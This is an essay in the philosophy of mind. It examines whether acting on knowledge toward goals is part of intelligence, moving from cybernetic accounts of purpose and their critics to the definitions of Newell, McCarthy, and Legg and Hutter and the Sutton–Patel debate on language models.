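The patient presumably wants the water and knows where it should go, and the hand responds to its distance from the mouth. So a system can act on information in pursuit of a goal and still fail badly. The machine with *k* at 2.5 uses its measurements as consistently as the machine with *k* at 0.5, but it would do better to ignore them, because with *k* at 0 it would stay 8 metres off instead of ending up 40.5 metres off. Choosing a good *k* requires some knowledge of how far a correction will move the machine, an intuition that later theorems about control and models made precise.

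### What remains of Aristotle

The cybernetic account keeps Aristotle's idea that we can explain a movement by the end it serves. On Corcilius's reading of Aristotle, an animal's present awareness of food starts its movement, much as a present signal from the target starts the torpedo's. Neither explanation requires a future event to cause a present one.

Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that scientists had rejected teleology mainly because of this supposed backward causation, and had discarded the useful notion of purpose along with it. So they set final causes aside, and said that purposefulness as they defined it is "quite independent of causality, initial or final". Nahas reasonably finds this very odd, since a torpedo's turns have causes. He prefers to interpret them as assigning questions about causes to the study of an object's inner workings, and questions about purpose to the study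 of its behaviour.

The cybernetic account leaves out desire altogether. Nothing in a torpedo corresponds to the warmth and chill that Aristotle thought pleasure and pain produce in an animal's body. The error in the torpedo's course turns the rudder, and the torpedo doesn't need to find the target pleasant. The account also leaves out the animal's own good. Aristotle's animals pursue what preserves them, or seems to, whereas a torpedo destroys itself when it reaches its goal.

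Rosenblueth and his colleagues could have kept self-maintenance in their account of purpose. He had worked at Harvard with Walter Cannon, who developed the theory of homeostasis, which explains how a body keeps its internal conditions steady and so stays alive. But as Nahas points out, early cybernetic writing on purpose pays little attention to self-maintenance. Even Ross Ashby, the cybernetician who took the idea most seriously, compared an organism's vital conditions to the readings on a ship's dials, which the crew must keep within limits, although a ship doesn't keep itself in existence by keeping those readings steady.

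### Taylor's objections

The philosopher Richard Taylor objected to the paper seven years later. *Philosophy of Science* printed his criticism, a reply by Rosenblueth and Wiener, and his rejoinder in its October 1950 issue. In their reply, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor seemed to object emphatically to nearly everything in the original paper.

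One of the minor objections, from Taylor (1950) in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, is that if behaviour is any change with respect to the surroundings, a motionless object "behaves" whenever other things move around it.

His complaint about interpretation is more serious. If behaviour is purposeful whenever someone *may* interpret it as directed at a goal, we can treat the final state of any process as its goal. Taylor thought we can't identify a machine's goal without implicitly relying on the purposes of the people who use it. In his example, a ship tows a torpedo by a cable fixed to the torpedo's nose. When the ship turns, the cable pulls the torpedo back into line, and eventually the torpedo may hit the ship. The torpedo looks as if it were correcting its errors, yet nobody would say that its goal was to hit the ship.

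The original paper has an easy answer to this. The ship supplies the energy, so the towed torpedo is passive and can't be purposeful. But Rosenblueth and Wiener gave up that answer in their reply when, as Nahas reports, they revised the classification to allow passive purposeful behaviour, such as the movement of a compass needle. They also insisted that we must be able to recognise purpose from the act itself, without studying or speculating about the structure of the thing that acts. They treated some of Taylor's other points as merely verbal, and accused him of relying on an outdated, Newtonian picture of causes. The second criticism may be fair to his physics, but it doesn't tell us how to distinguish the towed torpedo from one that steers itself. The obvious way is to check for a sensor and a rudder, which their method doesn't allow.

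Taylor also objected that some goals don't exist. If a goal is a relation to another object, that object has to exist, but people also search purposefully for things that aren't there. The philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had discussed this problem in 1918 with the example of a person hunting for a pin. The person isn't responding to any particular pin, and there may be no pin in the room. Perry's answer, which Nahas quotes, was that finding a pin is related to the search as a hypothetical key is related to the lock it would fit.

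A feedback theorist can say something similar. A thermostat set to 20 degrees keeps calling for heat in a house where the boiler has failed, even though no room is at 20 degrees or ever will be. Its goal is the setting on its dial, which it compares with the room's temperature. I don't think this is a problem for feedback as such, but it is one for the 1943 definition, because the dial is part of the thermostat and we would have to look at the mechanism to find the goal.

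### Taylor's alternative

Rosenblueth and Wiener had criticized Taylor for never saying what he thought purpose was. In his rejoinder he accepted the criticism and answered that something behaves purposefully if it wants a certain outcome and does what it believes will bring that outcome about. He added that an agent doesn't have to watch its own behaviour to find out what its purpose is. He also pointed out that the cybernetic thesis was not new, since Perry had discussed thermostats and steam-engine governors in much the same terms in 1917.

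Taylor's account deals easily with the missing pin, because people can want things that don't exist. It also excludes the towed torpedo and brings back the desire that the cyberneticians had left out. But Taylor used "desire" and "belief" very broadly. He says that a man whose chair collapses under him believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair. If beliefs can be that tacit, someone who thinks the torpedo has a purpose will ask why it doesn't "believe" that its target is to the left. Taylor would need to say what the man has that a torpedo lacks, and the chair example doesn't explain the difference.

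### Marbles and pendulums

Counting a compass needle as goal-directed makes it hard to exclude a marble in a bowl. The needle swings back to north when pushed, much as the marble rolls back to the bottom, and hardly anyone thinks the marble has a goal. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, calls this the equilibrium problem and discusses several attempts to solve it.

The philosopher Ernest Nagel gave two signs of goal-directed behaviour. It is *plastic* if the system can reach the goal by different paths or from different starting points, and *persistent* if the system adjusts when something could keep it from the goal. The body's control of water in the blood has both. When the concentration moves away from about 90%, the kidneys and muscles change how fast they remove and release water until the concentration returns to that level. But the marble also has both, and Nagel conceded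 that almost any process that restores an equilibrium would too, which would make the idea of goal-directedness useless.

He therefore added that the balance between what disturbs the system and what restores it must come from how the system is put together, not from the laws of nature alone. A steam engine's governor passes this test, because if we disconnect it, the engine can run at any speed whatever the position of the governor's arms. Bedau replies that the marble passes too. If we smash the bowl, nothing brings the marble back, so that balance also depended on how somebody had arranged the parts.

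Larry Wright, another philosopher, proposed a different fix in the 1970s. On his account, a system does something for the sake of a goal if doing it tends to bring the goal about, and the system does it *because* of that tendency. The marble fails the second condition because it rolls downhill due to gravity, and would do so whether or not that led to the middle of a bowl. The snake meets both conditions, since snakes strike as they do because such strikes caught prey for their ancestors. The hunt for the missing pin does too, because searching is the sort of thing that tends to turn up pins. Wright's account is a clear improvement on the 1943 definition, but applying it requires knowing a behaviour's history as well as observing the behaviour.

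A thermostat also passes Wright's test. It turns the heater on in a cold room because that tends to warm the room, which is why an engineer wired it that way. But this explanation depends on the engineer wanting a warm room, and it doesn't imply that warmth matters to the thermostat. Bedau thinks accounts of this general kind, from Wiener's to Nagel's, fail because they try to define goal-directedness without mentioning value.

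### Whose purpose is it?

The philosopher Hans Jonas had made a related objection in 1952. *Naturalized Teleology* (Sachs, 2022) sets out his argument, which starts with a human pilot steering a torpedo. The purpose is the pilot's, and the torpedo is the pilot's instrument. The pilot is then replaced with a device that takes in signals and moves the rudder. Jonas saw no reason to think that this device, which is one more mechanical part, acquires a purpose by taking over the pilot's job. The torpedo as a whole doesn't acquire one either, because it still carries out what somebody else wants. As Nahas puts it, Jonas accused the cyberneticians of confusing serving a purpose with carrying one out.

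According to Jonas, the torpedo lacks need. A living thing is separate from its surroundings but can't survive without taking things in from them, a condition he called "needful freedom". An animal hunts because it will die if it doesn't eat. Feedback may be necessary for this kind of purpose, but Jonas held that it can't be sufficient, because a loop of signals doesn't explain why any outcome should matter to the thing containing the loop.

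One response is to deny that anything is missing. *The Teleological Mechanism*, an online essay that builds on the 1943 paper, proposes that systems with active, purposeful, feedback-driven behaviour are the ones that "care". It includes people, bacteria, evolution and AI. By this definition, a thermostat would care about the temperature. We can use the word that way, but Jonas could reply that the essay has only named the feedback and has not answered his question about need.

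The dispute comes partly from two meanings of "intrinsic". When Rosenblueth and colleagues call a torpedo intrinsically purposeful, they mean that it steers itself, whereas a gun depends on someone to aim it. When Jonas and Nahas deny that a machine's purpose is intrinsic, they mean that the end isn't the machine's own. These claims are compatible, since a torpedo can steer itself toward an end that isn't its own.

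If Jonas is right about need, where a goal came from doesn't settle whether it is the system's own. Breeders gave sheepdogs their urge to herd for the benefit of farmers, but a sheepdog still has needs, and the dog itself gets restless when it can't work. If lightning struck a scrapyard and happened to assemble a working torpedo, nobody would have imposed a goal on it, but still nothing would be at stake for it.

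Sachs agrees with Jonas about feedback but not about mechanism in general. He relies on recent work in theoretical biology that explains living things by how they are organised. A cell takes in matter and energy from outside, and its parts build and maintain one another, so the cell's activity helps keep the cell in existence. A torpedo's feedback loop is also a circle of causes, but its steering does nothing to maintain its rudder. Sachs argues that the cell's kind of organisation explains needful freedom without appeal to anything supernatural. Weber and Varela (2002), in *Life after Kant*, had earlier joined Jonas's ideas about natural purposes to the theory that organisms produce themselves. If such accounts succeed, today's thermostats and torpedoes have no ends of their own because of how engineers have organised them, and a machine that kept itself going as a cell does might have such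 ends.

Jonas had a further reason for doubting that science could ever account for purpose. He imagined an observer who knew all the laws of physics and nothing else. This observer would see atoms coming together for a while and moving apart, but would never notice that some of these collections were individuals with needs. He thought we notice because we are alive ourselves. Sachs replies that biology can describe the organisation that makes an organism an individual, so it doesn't have to rely on our experience of being one.

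### Nahas against the artefact model

Nahas sides with Jonas and extends the criticism to a family of theories that use machines to understand purpose in organisms, an approach he calls the artefact model. His central argument is that an artefact's purpose depends on the purposes of agents. A knife is for cutting because people make and use knives to cut. Its purpose is *extrinsic*, meaning that it derives from something else that has purposes. Extrinsic purpose therefore can't be the only kind, and a theory that starts from artefacts takes for granted the agents it should be explaining. Nahas would start instead from agents, which he describes as systems that pursue a way of life through many goal-directed activities over the whole life cycle. An artefact then has a function when it contributes to some agent's goal.

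The argument is convincing for knives but less conclusive for torpedoes, because a torpedo keeps turning toward its target even if the crew that launched it has changed its mind or died. We need the crew to explain why the torpedo exists and what it is for, but not to explain why it has just turned left. Nahas also rightly notes that Rosenblueth and colleagues never claimed that organisms are like machines in general. They compared only the relation between behaviour and surroundings, and acknowledged deep differences in structure and material.

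So feedback can explain what a system steers toward without explaining for whose sake it does so. The middle form of the constitutive claim requires only that a system have a goal it steers toward, which a torpedo can have. The strong form requires the system to have ends of its own, and if Jonas and Nahas are right, steering alone cannot provide them.

### The thermostat

A thermostat registers whether the room is colder than its setting and uses that information to switch the heater on or off. If we count the information as knowledge, under the loose definition, the thermostat reliably integrates knowledge and action. It satisfies the weak form of the claim, because it uses that knowledge when someone supplies an end. It arguably satisfies the middle form too, because it keeps steering toward the set temperature without further instructions. Yet few people would call it intelligent, so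 integrating knowledge and action can't be sufficient for intelligence.

This is compatible with the constitutive claim, which says only that using knowledge to guide action is part of what intelligence is. Something can have that part without being intelligent, just as a motor on a workbench isn't a car. It does refute the definition of intelligence as integration alone, unless its defenders accept that a thermostat has a very small amount of intelligence. Some behaviourists of Perry's time would have been sympathetic to that view, since they saw no sharp break between the purposive behaviour of simple organisms and human intelligence. The risk is the one Nagel saw with the marble, that a word that applies to nearly everything no longer distinguishes one thing from another.

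A defender of the claim could instead set a stricter standard for knowledge. Miehling and colleagues require a system to represent how its actions lead to outcomes, and a thermostat doesn't. But someone who holds the separability view can use this answer to support it. The thermostat, the cat and the archer all act on their information, but each can foresee more than the one before. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that people may differ from other mammals partly because they can make higher-order predictions. If foresight makes the difference, perhaps intelligence consists of foresight and doesn't include acting on it.

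Their examples can't establish that much, because each involves prediction in pursuit of a target. The cat, for example, predicts the mouse's path while chasing it. None of the examples involves something that predicts without acting, as the Atlas does.

Perry thought that even predictive adjustment might fall short of real purpose. He argued that we can properly speak of means and ends only when an animal tries one action after another and learns which of them works, because only then has it chosen the action for its results. The thermostat fails this test on both knowledge and action. If the boiler breaks, it keeps signaling for heat all night, because it can't detect that the signal has stopped working and has no other action to try. A person in the same room can discover that the boiler is broken and light a fire or put on a coat.

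## The view that intelligence is knowledge put to use

A person who finds the boiler broken and lights a fire instead is pursuing the same goal, warmth, by different means. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the American psychologist William James treated the ability to change means while keeping the same goal as the test of whether a mind is at work. Later philosophers and AI researchers developed this idea into the view that intelligence is the ability to use knowledge in pursuit of goals.

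### Romeo and the iron filings

James begins with iron filings that fly toward a magnet. If someone covers the magnet's poles with a card, the filings press against the card forever instead of going round it. Romeo wants Juliet, and he too moves toward her in a straight line if nothing is in the way. But if someone builds a wall between them, he climbs it. Air bubbles rising through water get stuck under an upturned jar, while a frog trapped there and needing to breathe searches until it finds its way down and out under the rim.

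The filings follow a fixed path, so whether they reach the magnet depends on what happens to be in the way. Romeo and the frog keep the same goal and change their path when something blocks it. James concludes that pursuing future ends and choosing means to them is the "mark and criterion of the presence of mentality". The Courier passes this test when it finds the bridge closed and looks for another way round. The Moth would fail it, because it would press against the first fence between it and the light.

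However, a mark may be only a sign, and James uses his criterion mainly to decide which actions a book on psychology should cover. He also reports a hard case in which an experimenter puts acid on the right knee of a headless frog, and its right foot wipes the acid off. If the experimenter then amputates that foot, the frog often uses the left one. Some writers concluded that the frog's spinal cord acts for a purpose. James doesn't say whether they were right, and cites them only to show that everyone relies on the same test.

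*Introduction to William James* quotes a stronger statement by James that the knower is an actor and not a mirror passively reflecting whatever it finds. This statement makes action part of knowing but gives no argument for it. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle supplied one.

### Ryle's regress

Ryle (1946), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, attacked what he called the prevailing doctrine about intelligence, which he also called the "intellectualist legend". It holds that thinking consists of inner acts of considering propositions, and that a practical activity is intelligent only because such acts accompany it. On this view, an intelligent cook first considers the right rules about sauces and then follows them.

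His main objection is that the doctrine leads to an infinite regress. Suppose an act is intelligent only if the agent first considers a suitable rule. People can also consider rules well or badly, since a cook might think of a true but irrelevant rule about bread. So the considering has to be intelligent too, and by the same doctrine the cook must first consider a rule about which rules to consider, and so on without end. The cook could never start, but people do cook intelligently, so the doctrine is false.

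In *Acting Automatically*, Hertzberg (2023) uses an everyday example to argue that people must be able to use some skills without instructions. Following written instructions itself takes skill, such as knowing what a screwdriver is and how to use one. If every skilled performance needed instructions, people would need further instructions for applying the first ones, without end.

Ryle himself held that the intelligence of an act lies in how the person does it, and that doing it correctly isn't enough. In *The Concept of Mind* he remarks that a good clock keeps time and a trained seal performs its tricks flawlessly, but we don't call either of them intelligent. Intelligent performers also regulate what they do, for instance by noticing and correcting their mistakes.

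Ian Gallie identified a weak point in the regress argument as early as 1948, in a dilemma that Kremer (2017) reports in *Ryle's "Intellectualist Legend" in Historical Context*. If the doctrine defines an intelligent act as one that depends on an intelligent thought, the regress refutes it, but the definition was circular anyway. If the doctrine is instead a factual claim about practical acts, the regress needn't start, because the thought behind an act may not need another thought behind it. Jerry Fodor and later Jason Stanley similarly stopped the regress by supposing that automatic mechanisms, which aren't themselves intelligent, bring the right thought to mind.

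Kremer shows that philosophers including G. F. Stout and Susan Stebbing held views close to the one Ryle attacked, so Ryle did not invent his opponent. But this doesn't help Ryle's case against the factual version of the doctrine, which its defenders can still support by appealing to the automatic mechanisms.

### What survives the reply

Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something differs from knowing that something is the case. In 2001 Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. On their account, someone who knows how to ride a bicycle knows a fact about some way of riding, namely that it is a way for them to ride. Someone who knows that turning the knob will open the door just turns it, without first contemplating that fact. If people can act on facts this way, the regress never begins. According to Kremer, Stanley later complained that Ryle had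 refuted only a straw man, since it is absurd to suppose that people recite a proposition to themselves before every intelligent act.

The difficulty for this account is that a beginner can know the relevant fact and still fall off the bicycle. An instructor can give the beginner that knowledge by pointing at a cyclist and truthfully saying, "That is a way for you to ride." Stanley and Williamson therefore add that the rider must think of that way of riding in a practical manner, which they connect with dispositions to behave in certain ways. The addition may save their account, but it also makes the use of knowledge part of the account again, since the rider and the beginner know the same fact and differ in whether it can guide their riding.

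Ryle had anticipated opponents who would say that skilled people know the rules implicitly. He called this a "shuffle" because it doesn't explain how someone can accept the rules explicitly and still perform unintelligently. He imagined a clever chess player who teaches a dull one every rule and maxim he can think of. The pupil can recite them all but still plays stupidly because he can't tell when each one applies. Teaching him a further maxim about when to apply the others wouldn't help, because he could misapply that one too.

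This point holds even if Stanley and Williamson are right about knowing how. The pupil may lack a further piece of factual knowledge, held in a practical way, or something that isn't factual knowledge at all. Either way, he knows the maxims but isn't intelligent about chess, because he can't apply them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* reads Ryle as making the stronger claim that intelligence doesn't require grasping truths at all, but the constitutive claim requires only that having the knowledge isn't enough for intelligence.

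Ryle's argument supports the claim less in the case of the Atlas. He was explaining what makes theoretical activities clever as well as practical ones. The dull pupil would still be dull if he only analysed chess positions and never moved a piece, because he would still fail to see which maxims mattered. So someone can apply knowledge by using it to work out more knowledge, as the Atlas does whenever it computes a route from its map. Ryle shows that people exercise intelligence in doing things, but what they do could be silent thought.

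### Knowledge as a potential for action

Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, went further in 1980 and built action into the definition of knowledge. Engineers already described the same computer at several levels, from currents and voltages up to bits and then the symbols in a program. Newell proposed a *knowledge level* above the symbols, where an observer describes a system only by its knowledge, its goals and the actions its body can take.

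One law, which Newell called the principle of rationality, connects these: if an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. People rely on this law when they say things like "Sure, he'll fix it. He knows about cars." They predict what the man will do from what he knows and wants, without a theory of his brain.

Newell then defined an agent's knowledge as whatever an observer can ascribe to it so that the principle of rationality yields its behaviour. He described knowledge as "a potential for generating action", and in his theory only agents can have any. The Atlas, which has no goals and takes no actions, would therefore know nothing, and its map would just be a structure from which somebody else could get knowledge.

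The principle often leaves the choice of action open. If two actions lead to the same goal, the agent selects both and may take either. If it has two goals, it prefers an action that serves both, but there may not be one. Newell's example comes from Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?* A king makes his daughter's lover choose between two doors. One has a tiger behind it, and the other has a woman he will have to marry. The princess finds out which is which and signals a door to him. She knows everything relevant, but she wants him to live and also can't bear to lose him to a rival. Stockton ends the story without saying which door she chose. Newell accepted that his principle doesn't determine her choice. An observer could know everything she knows and wants and still be unable to tell which choice would be a rational use of her knowledge.

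Newell's remarks on chess contain a better argument for tying intelligence to goals than his definition does. There is no limit to the number of truths about a single chess position, such as whether the queen can take the pawn now, whether she could take it next move, or whether she could if the bishop moved. No finite system can store them all, so it has to work them out as needed. Newell points out that a simple procedure for generating truths would mostly produce uninteresting ones. A system shows intelligence by working out the truths that matter, and which ones matter depends on what it is trying to do.

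Newell's argument is a strong reason to think that an intelligent system needs some kind of aim, but that aim could be purely intellectual. A person solving a chess problem in her head also has to pick out the relevant facts, and her aim is only to find the answer. So the argument doesn't rule out a mind that wants to know things but never acts on what it knows.

### Seven goals out of ten

Newell later used the knowledge level to define intelligence. Augusto (2021), in *From Symbols to Knowledge Systems*, quotes the definition from Newell's 1990 book: a system is intelligent to the degree that it approximates a knowledge-level system. Rosenbloom, Newell and Laird (1989), in *Towards the Knowledge Level in Soar*, similarly describe intelligence as how well a system applies its knowledge to the tasks within its scope.

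Suppose a household robot has goals that include repairing ten faults, and what it knows would be enough to repair all of them. It repairs seven. It fails to fix the dripping tap because it never connects two facts from different pages of its manual. It is still searching its memory for the right wiring diagram when the fuse box burns out. It has the instructions for the door hinge but doesn't recognise the hinge as the kind they describe. If we simply count goals, it has brought its knowledge to bear on seven out of ten, and its intelligence is 0.7. (Newell's definition doesn't supply a numerical scale, and a better one might give some goals more weight.)

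An eleventh fault, in a gas heater the robot knows nothing about, wouldn't lower the score. A fault in the attic wouldn't lower it either if the robot knew how to repair it but couldn't climb the ladder. The robot lacks knowledge in the first case and power in the second, and neither is a lack of intelligence in Newell's sense.

An ignorant system can therefore be perfectly intelligent. A second robot knows only how to change light bulbs, has no other goals, and changes every bulb that fails. Because it attains its only goal, it scores higher than the robot that repaired seven different things. Most people would find this odd. Rosenbloom and colleagues make it less odd by separating intelligence from *generality*, which is the range of goals a system can have, of knowledge it can acquire and use, and of ways it can interact with its surroundings. The bulb changer is perfectly intelligent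 but has almost no generality. Much the same is true of a thermostat, so the complaint that it is too simple to count as intelligent can be put more precisely as a complaint that it lacks generality.

Ignorance can count against an agent's intelligence under this definition. If the first robot knows that a manual for the gas heater is in the cupboard and that reading it would help, the principle of rationality says it should read the manual. If it doesn't, it has failed to use something it knew.

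No physical system can be perfectly intelligent across a wide range, because it would need unlimited memory and processing to make everything it knew available for every goal at once. Real systems have to decide within a limited time, and Rosenbloom and colleagues say these systems can only approximate the ideal. Psychologists and AI researchers have since measured gaps between what people and language models know and what they do.

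The score also requires a way to count the ten that doesn't depend on the seven. If we judged what the robot knew only by what it achieved, we would blame every failure on missing knowledge, and every system would come out as perfectly intelligent. Newell answers that an observer may credit a system with whatever the observer could learn from the structures inside it. We read the robot's manual, see that it covers the tap, and count the tap among the ten. This works well enough for a robot with a manual, but it weakens the link between knowledge and action, because the observer has credited the robot with knowledge that didn't produce any action, and could credit the Atlas with knowledge in the same way.

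The Atlas has no goals, so it can't be scored by the share of its goals it attains. Newell's definition therefore doesn't apply to the Atlas, and so doesn't rank it below the Courier.

### A formula for achieving goals

John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, offered a shorter definition that many AI researchers still use. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), he calls intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The word "computational" excludes physical abilities such as strength, so a strong swimmer who can reach an island that a weak one can't isn't more intelligent for that reason. McCarthy also acknowledges that there is no solid definition independent of human intelligence yet, because researchers can't say in general which kinds of computation should be called intelligent.

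Legg and Hutter tried to supply one that doesn't refer to humans, by expressing the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, which the formula treats as a policy. At each step the agent picks an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
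- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in environment μ, a number between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so simple environments count for more.
- Υ(π), with the Greek capital upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

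A simple example has two agents and only three environments. The first environment rewards pulling a lever, the second rewards repeating the last symbol shown, and the third rewards doing nothing. One agent, the Oracle, predicts everything perfectly in all three, including what each action would earn, but always does nothing. The other, the Fumbler, predicts badly but acts on its guesses.

| Environment | K | Weight | Oracle's reward | Fumbler's reward |
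|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull the lever | 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Repeat the symbol | 4 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Do nothing | 4 | 0.0625 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.0625 | 0.125 |

The Fumbler scores twice as much as the Oracle. An agent that had the Oracle's knowledge and used it would score 0.25, the maximum. A stone would score the same as the Oracle, whose points all come from one environment that happens to reward inactivity.

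The result depends partly on the weights, which are based on the length of the shortest program that describes each environment. That length depends on the programming language, and the Oracle would do well if the language made environments that reward stillness very simple to describe. No one can calculate a real agent's exact score either, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for every environment. Legg and Hutter's formula is an ideal against which to judge practical tests.

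The Oracle's low score doesn't independently support the claim that acting on knowledge is part of intelligence. The formula counts only actions and rewards, so a prediction that never affects an action can't raise the score. Anyone who thinks the Oracle is brilliant even though it doesn't act will reply that Legg and Hutter have measured something other than intelligence.

### Sutton on language models

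Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, used McCarthy's definition to deny that language models are intelligent. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he says that "having a goal is the essence of intelligence". He says a system without goals is just a behaving system and nothing special.

Sutton argues that in reinforcement learning the right action is the one that gets reward, so a system can test its beliefs about what to do. A language model learns from text what a person said in some situation. Sutton thinks this gives the model no goal and therefore no right thing to say, so nothing makes the model's supposed knowledge true or false. He also denies that language models have world models. They can predict what a person would say, but in his view they can't predict what will happen.

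Patel suggests that a language model does have a goal, which is to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Sutton answers that this isn't a substantive goal, because predicting tokens doesn't influence which tokens arrive and so doesn't change the world.

Sutton has a point, because a system can remove a mismatch between its prediction and what happens by changing either one. A model training on a fixed text can change only its prediction, whereas even a thermostat can change what happens, by warming the room. In his follow-up essay, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel argues that imitation is just reinforcement learning with an episode one token long, in which the reward depends on how well the model guessed. The comparison is less convincing than it looks, because in ordinary reinforcement learning an action can change what the system meets next, while in a fixed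 text the next word is the same whatever the model guesses.

Patel's other objections are stronger. Predicting trillions of tokens of text about the world seems to require learning a great deal about it. He argues in the essay that refusing to call the result a world model defines the term by how someone thinks such a model must be built, rather than by what it can do. When Sutton says that language models are never surprised by what happens, Patel replies that a model working on a mathematics problem will notice that its approach is failing and try another. But Sutton wants an unexpected event to cause a lasting change in the system itself. That is a requirement about learning, and a system could have a goal without meeting it.

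Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. Patel points to a model that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and says it seems to have the goal of getting problems right. Sutton partly agrees. He says such systems can have the goal of finding a proof in mathematics, and that "they are in some way given that goal". But he says the empirical world is different because a system has to learn the consequences of its actions there.

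Once Sutton has accepted this, his denial that language models have goals applies at most to models that have only learned to predict text. The models people use have had much further training, and by his own definition they can be intelligent at least where that training gave them goals. His earlier writing also suggests that these models can have goals. According to Matuschak's *Rich Sutton*, a set of notes on a 2016 post, Sutton then held that a system has a goal when thinking of it in terms of outcomes is more useful than thinking of it in terms of mechanisms. A programmer watching a language model repair software will usually find it more useful to ask what outcome it is working toward than to trace its billions of internal numbers.

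Whether intelligence needs goals is a separate question, and Sutton's argument that it does has a gap. He says that without a goal there is no right or wrong, but he also says that predictions have "ground truth" because you can check them against what happens. You can find out that a forecast of rain was wrong without having a goal. In Sutton's account, an agent has four parts: a policy, an estimate of how well things are going, a perception of the present situation, and a model of what would follow from each action. He says that the agent learns the model from what happens and not from reward. So the model, which holds most of the agent's knowledge, can be right or wrong without any goal. Goals determine which actions are right, but Sutton hasn't shown that they also determine which beliefs are right.

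Patel grants that language models learn inefficiently, depend on a limited supply of human data, and don't keep learning while people use them. These may be serious faults in a design for an intelligent machine, but they are irrelevant to whether a mind without goals could be intelligent.

Sutton thinks he is defending an old and ordinary view. He calls himself a classicist, and in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* he says he is thinking in the ordinary way while everyone else is "thinking a bit weird". James certainly agrees with him, but Aristotle does not, since he ranked contemplation above every practical activity.

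### Motivation without a body

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, hold that intelligence requires goals but not a living body, even though the goals we know best come from hunger, pain and the need to survive. They treat intelligence as a combination of motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience.

They argue for motivation on the grounds that an agent pursuing a goal must rank some states as better than others. A purely predictive system models which symbols tend to follow which, but it doesn't rank them. The ranking must come from *grounding*, their term for a consistent connection between symbols and things outside the symbols. For example, human ratings of a language model's answers connect those answers with what people prefer. Grounding can come from a body or from a digital environment that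 responds to an agent in regular ways.

They imagine a language model on a server that can browse the internet, keep files and write its own tools. A human tells it to earn a certain amount of money within a fixed time. The human will follow its direct instructions, such as proving to a website that a person is present, but contributes no ideas. The agent could sell small programs or data processing, compare the earnings from each, and expand whatever works best. It has a goal, knowledge and feedback, but no body apart from the hardware that every program needs.

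This case makes it plausible that goal-directed intelligence doesn't need a living body. Ma and Narayanan describe survival as simply a difficult, long-lasting goal in a changing environment, and argue that a hard enough goal in a digital environment could require as much intelligence. Hans Jonas would object that they leave out need, since nothing happens to the agent if it earns no money. They could reply that need explains why a goal matters to an animal, but not how cleverly the animal pursues it.

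Ma and Narayanan give weaker support for the claim that intelligence requires motivation. They collect five established definitions of intelligence and argue that an agent with all four properties would satisfy each of them. This shows at most that the four properties together are enough for intelligence. They add that prediction alone satisfies none of the five definitions, but this doesn't show that motivation is necessary, because a system might predict, understand causes and learn without being motivated to do anything. The psychologist Linda Gottfredson's definition, one of the five, lists reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning from experience. Ma and Narayanan simply assert that planning and problem solving are applications of reasoning to goals. They are probably right about planning, but someone can reason about the causes of a war that ended centuries ago without having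 any plan.

### Intelligence or success?

One objection to defining intelligence in terms of achieving goals is that this describes success rather than intelligence. A fool can win the lottery, and a rich person can reach their goals by paying smarter people to pursue them.

The better definitions distinguish intelligence from luck, wealth and physical strength. Molina (2026) collects several in *What Is an Intelligent System?*. James Albus defines intelligence as selecting actions that make a system more likely to achieve its goals in an uncertain environment, which buying a lottery ticket hardly does, even for the winner. Ray Kurzweil's definition includes making the best use of limited resources, so wealth alone doesn't count. McCarthy's word "computational" excludes physical strength, and Newell's definition compares what a system achieves with what its own knowledge and abilities would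 allow. Legg and Hutter average performance over so many environments that luck in a few of them makes little difference.

Molina raises another problem, which is that success means something different in each task. For a self-driving car it may mean a short journey, although safety, comfort and fuel also matter. None of these is comparable with a correct diagnosis. Researchers can convert everything into reward and add it up, as Legg and Hutter do, but somebody still has to decide how much each task counts, so a single number for intelligence includes a judgment about which successes matter.

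A further difficulty is that systems can produce the same successful behaviour in different ways. Legg and Hutter's formula would give Block's machine, with its stored replies, the same score as a thoughtful person who gave the same replies in every environment. Newell's theory doesn't clearly exclude the machine either, because he characterises knowledge entirely by what it does. Ryle would exclude it because it meets the standards of good conversation without applying them. The claim that acting on knowledge is part of what intelligence is needs Ryle's extra condition, that a system's knowledge must guide its action from within, but the definitions that are easiest to measure leave this condition out.

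### Whose goals?

None of these AI researchers requires a system to choose its own goals. Newell treats a goal as a description of a state of affairs that the agent strives to realise, and his theory does not restrict where the description comes from. In Legg and Hutter's formula, the reward comes from the environment. Sutton says that the reward function "is arbitrary"; for example, it is winning for a chess player and perhaps nuts for a squirrel. Ma and Narayanan say outright that an uncaring algorithm that only follows instructions could be intelligent. On this point, these researchers are close to Aristotle, who describes cleverness as the ability to find the means to any end, good or bad. Some other writers do include particular goals, such as acquiring resources, in their accounts of intelligence.

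It matters which goals we use when we measure a system. Suppose a chess master wants to cheer up a child and carefully loses to her without letting her notice. A test that rewards winning would give him a terrible score, even though he did very well by his own goal and needed most of his knowledge of chess to do it. Legg and Hutter's formula assumes that an agent is trying to get the reward on offer, so it underrates any agent trying to do something else. Newell's definition handles the case correctly because it compares the master's actions with his own goals, but an observer must first find out what those goals are.

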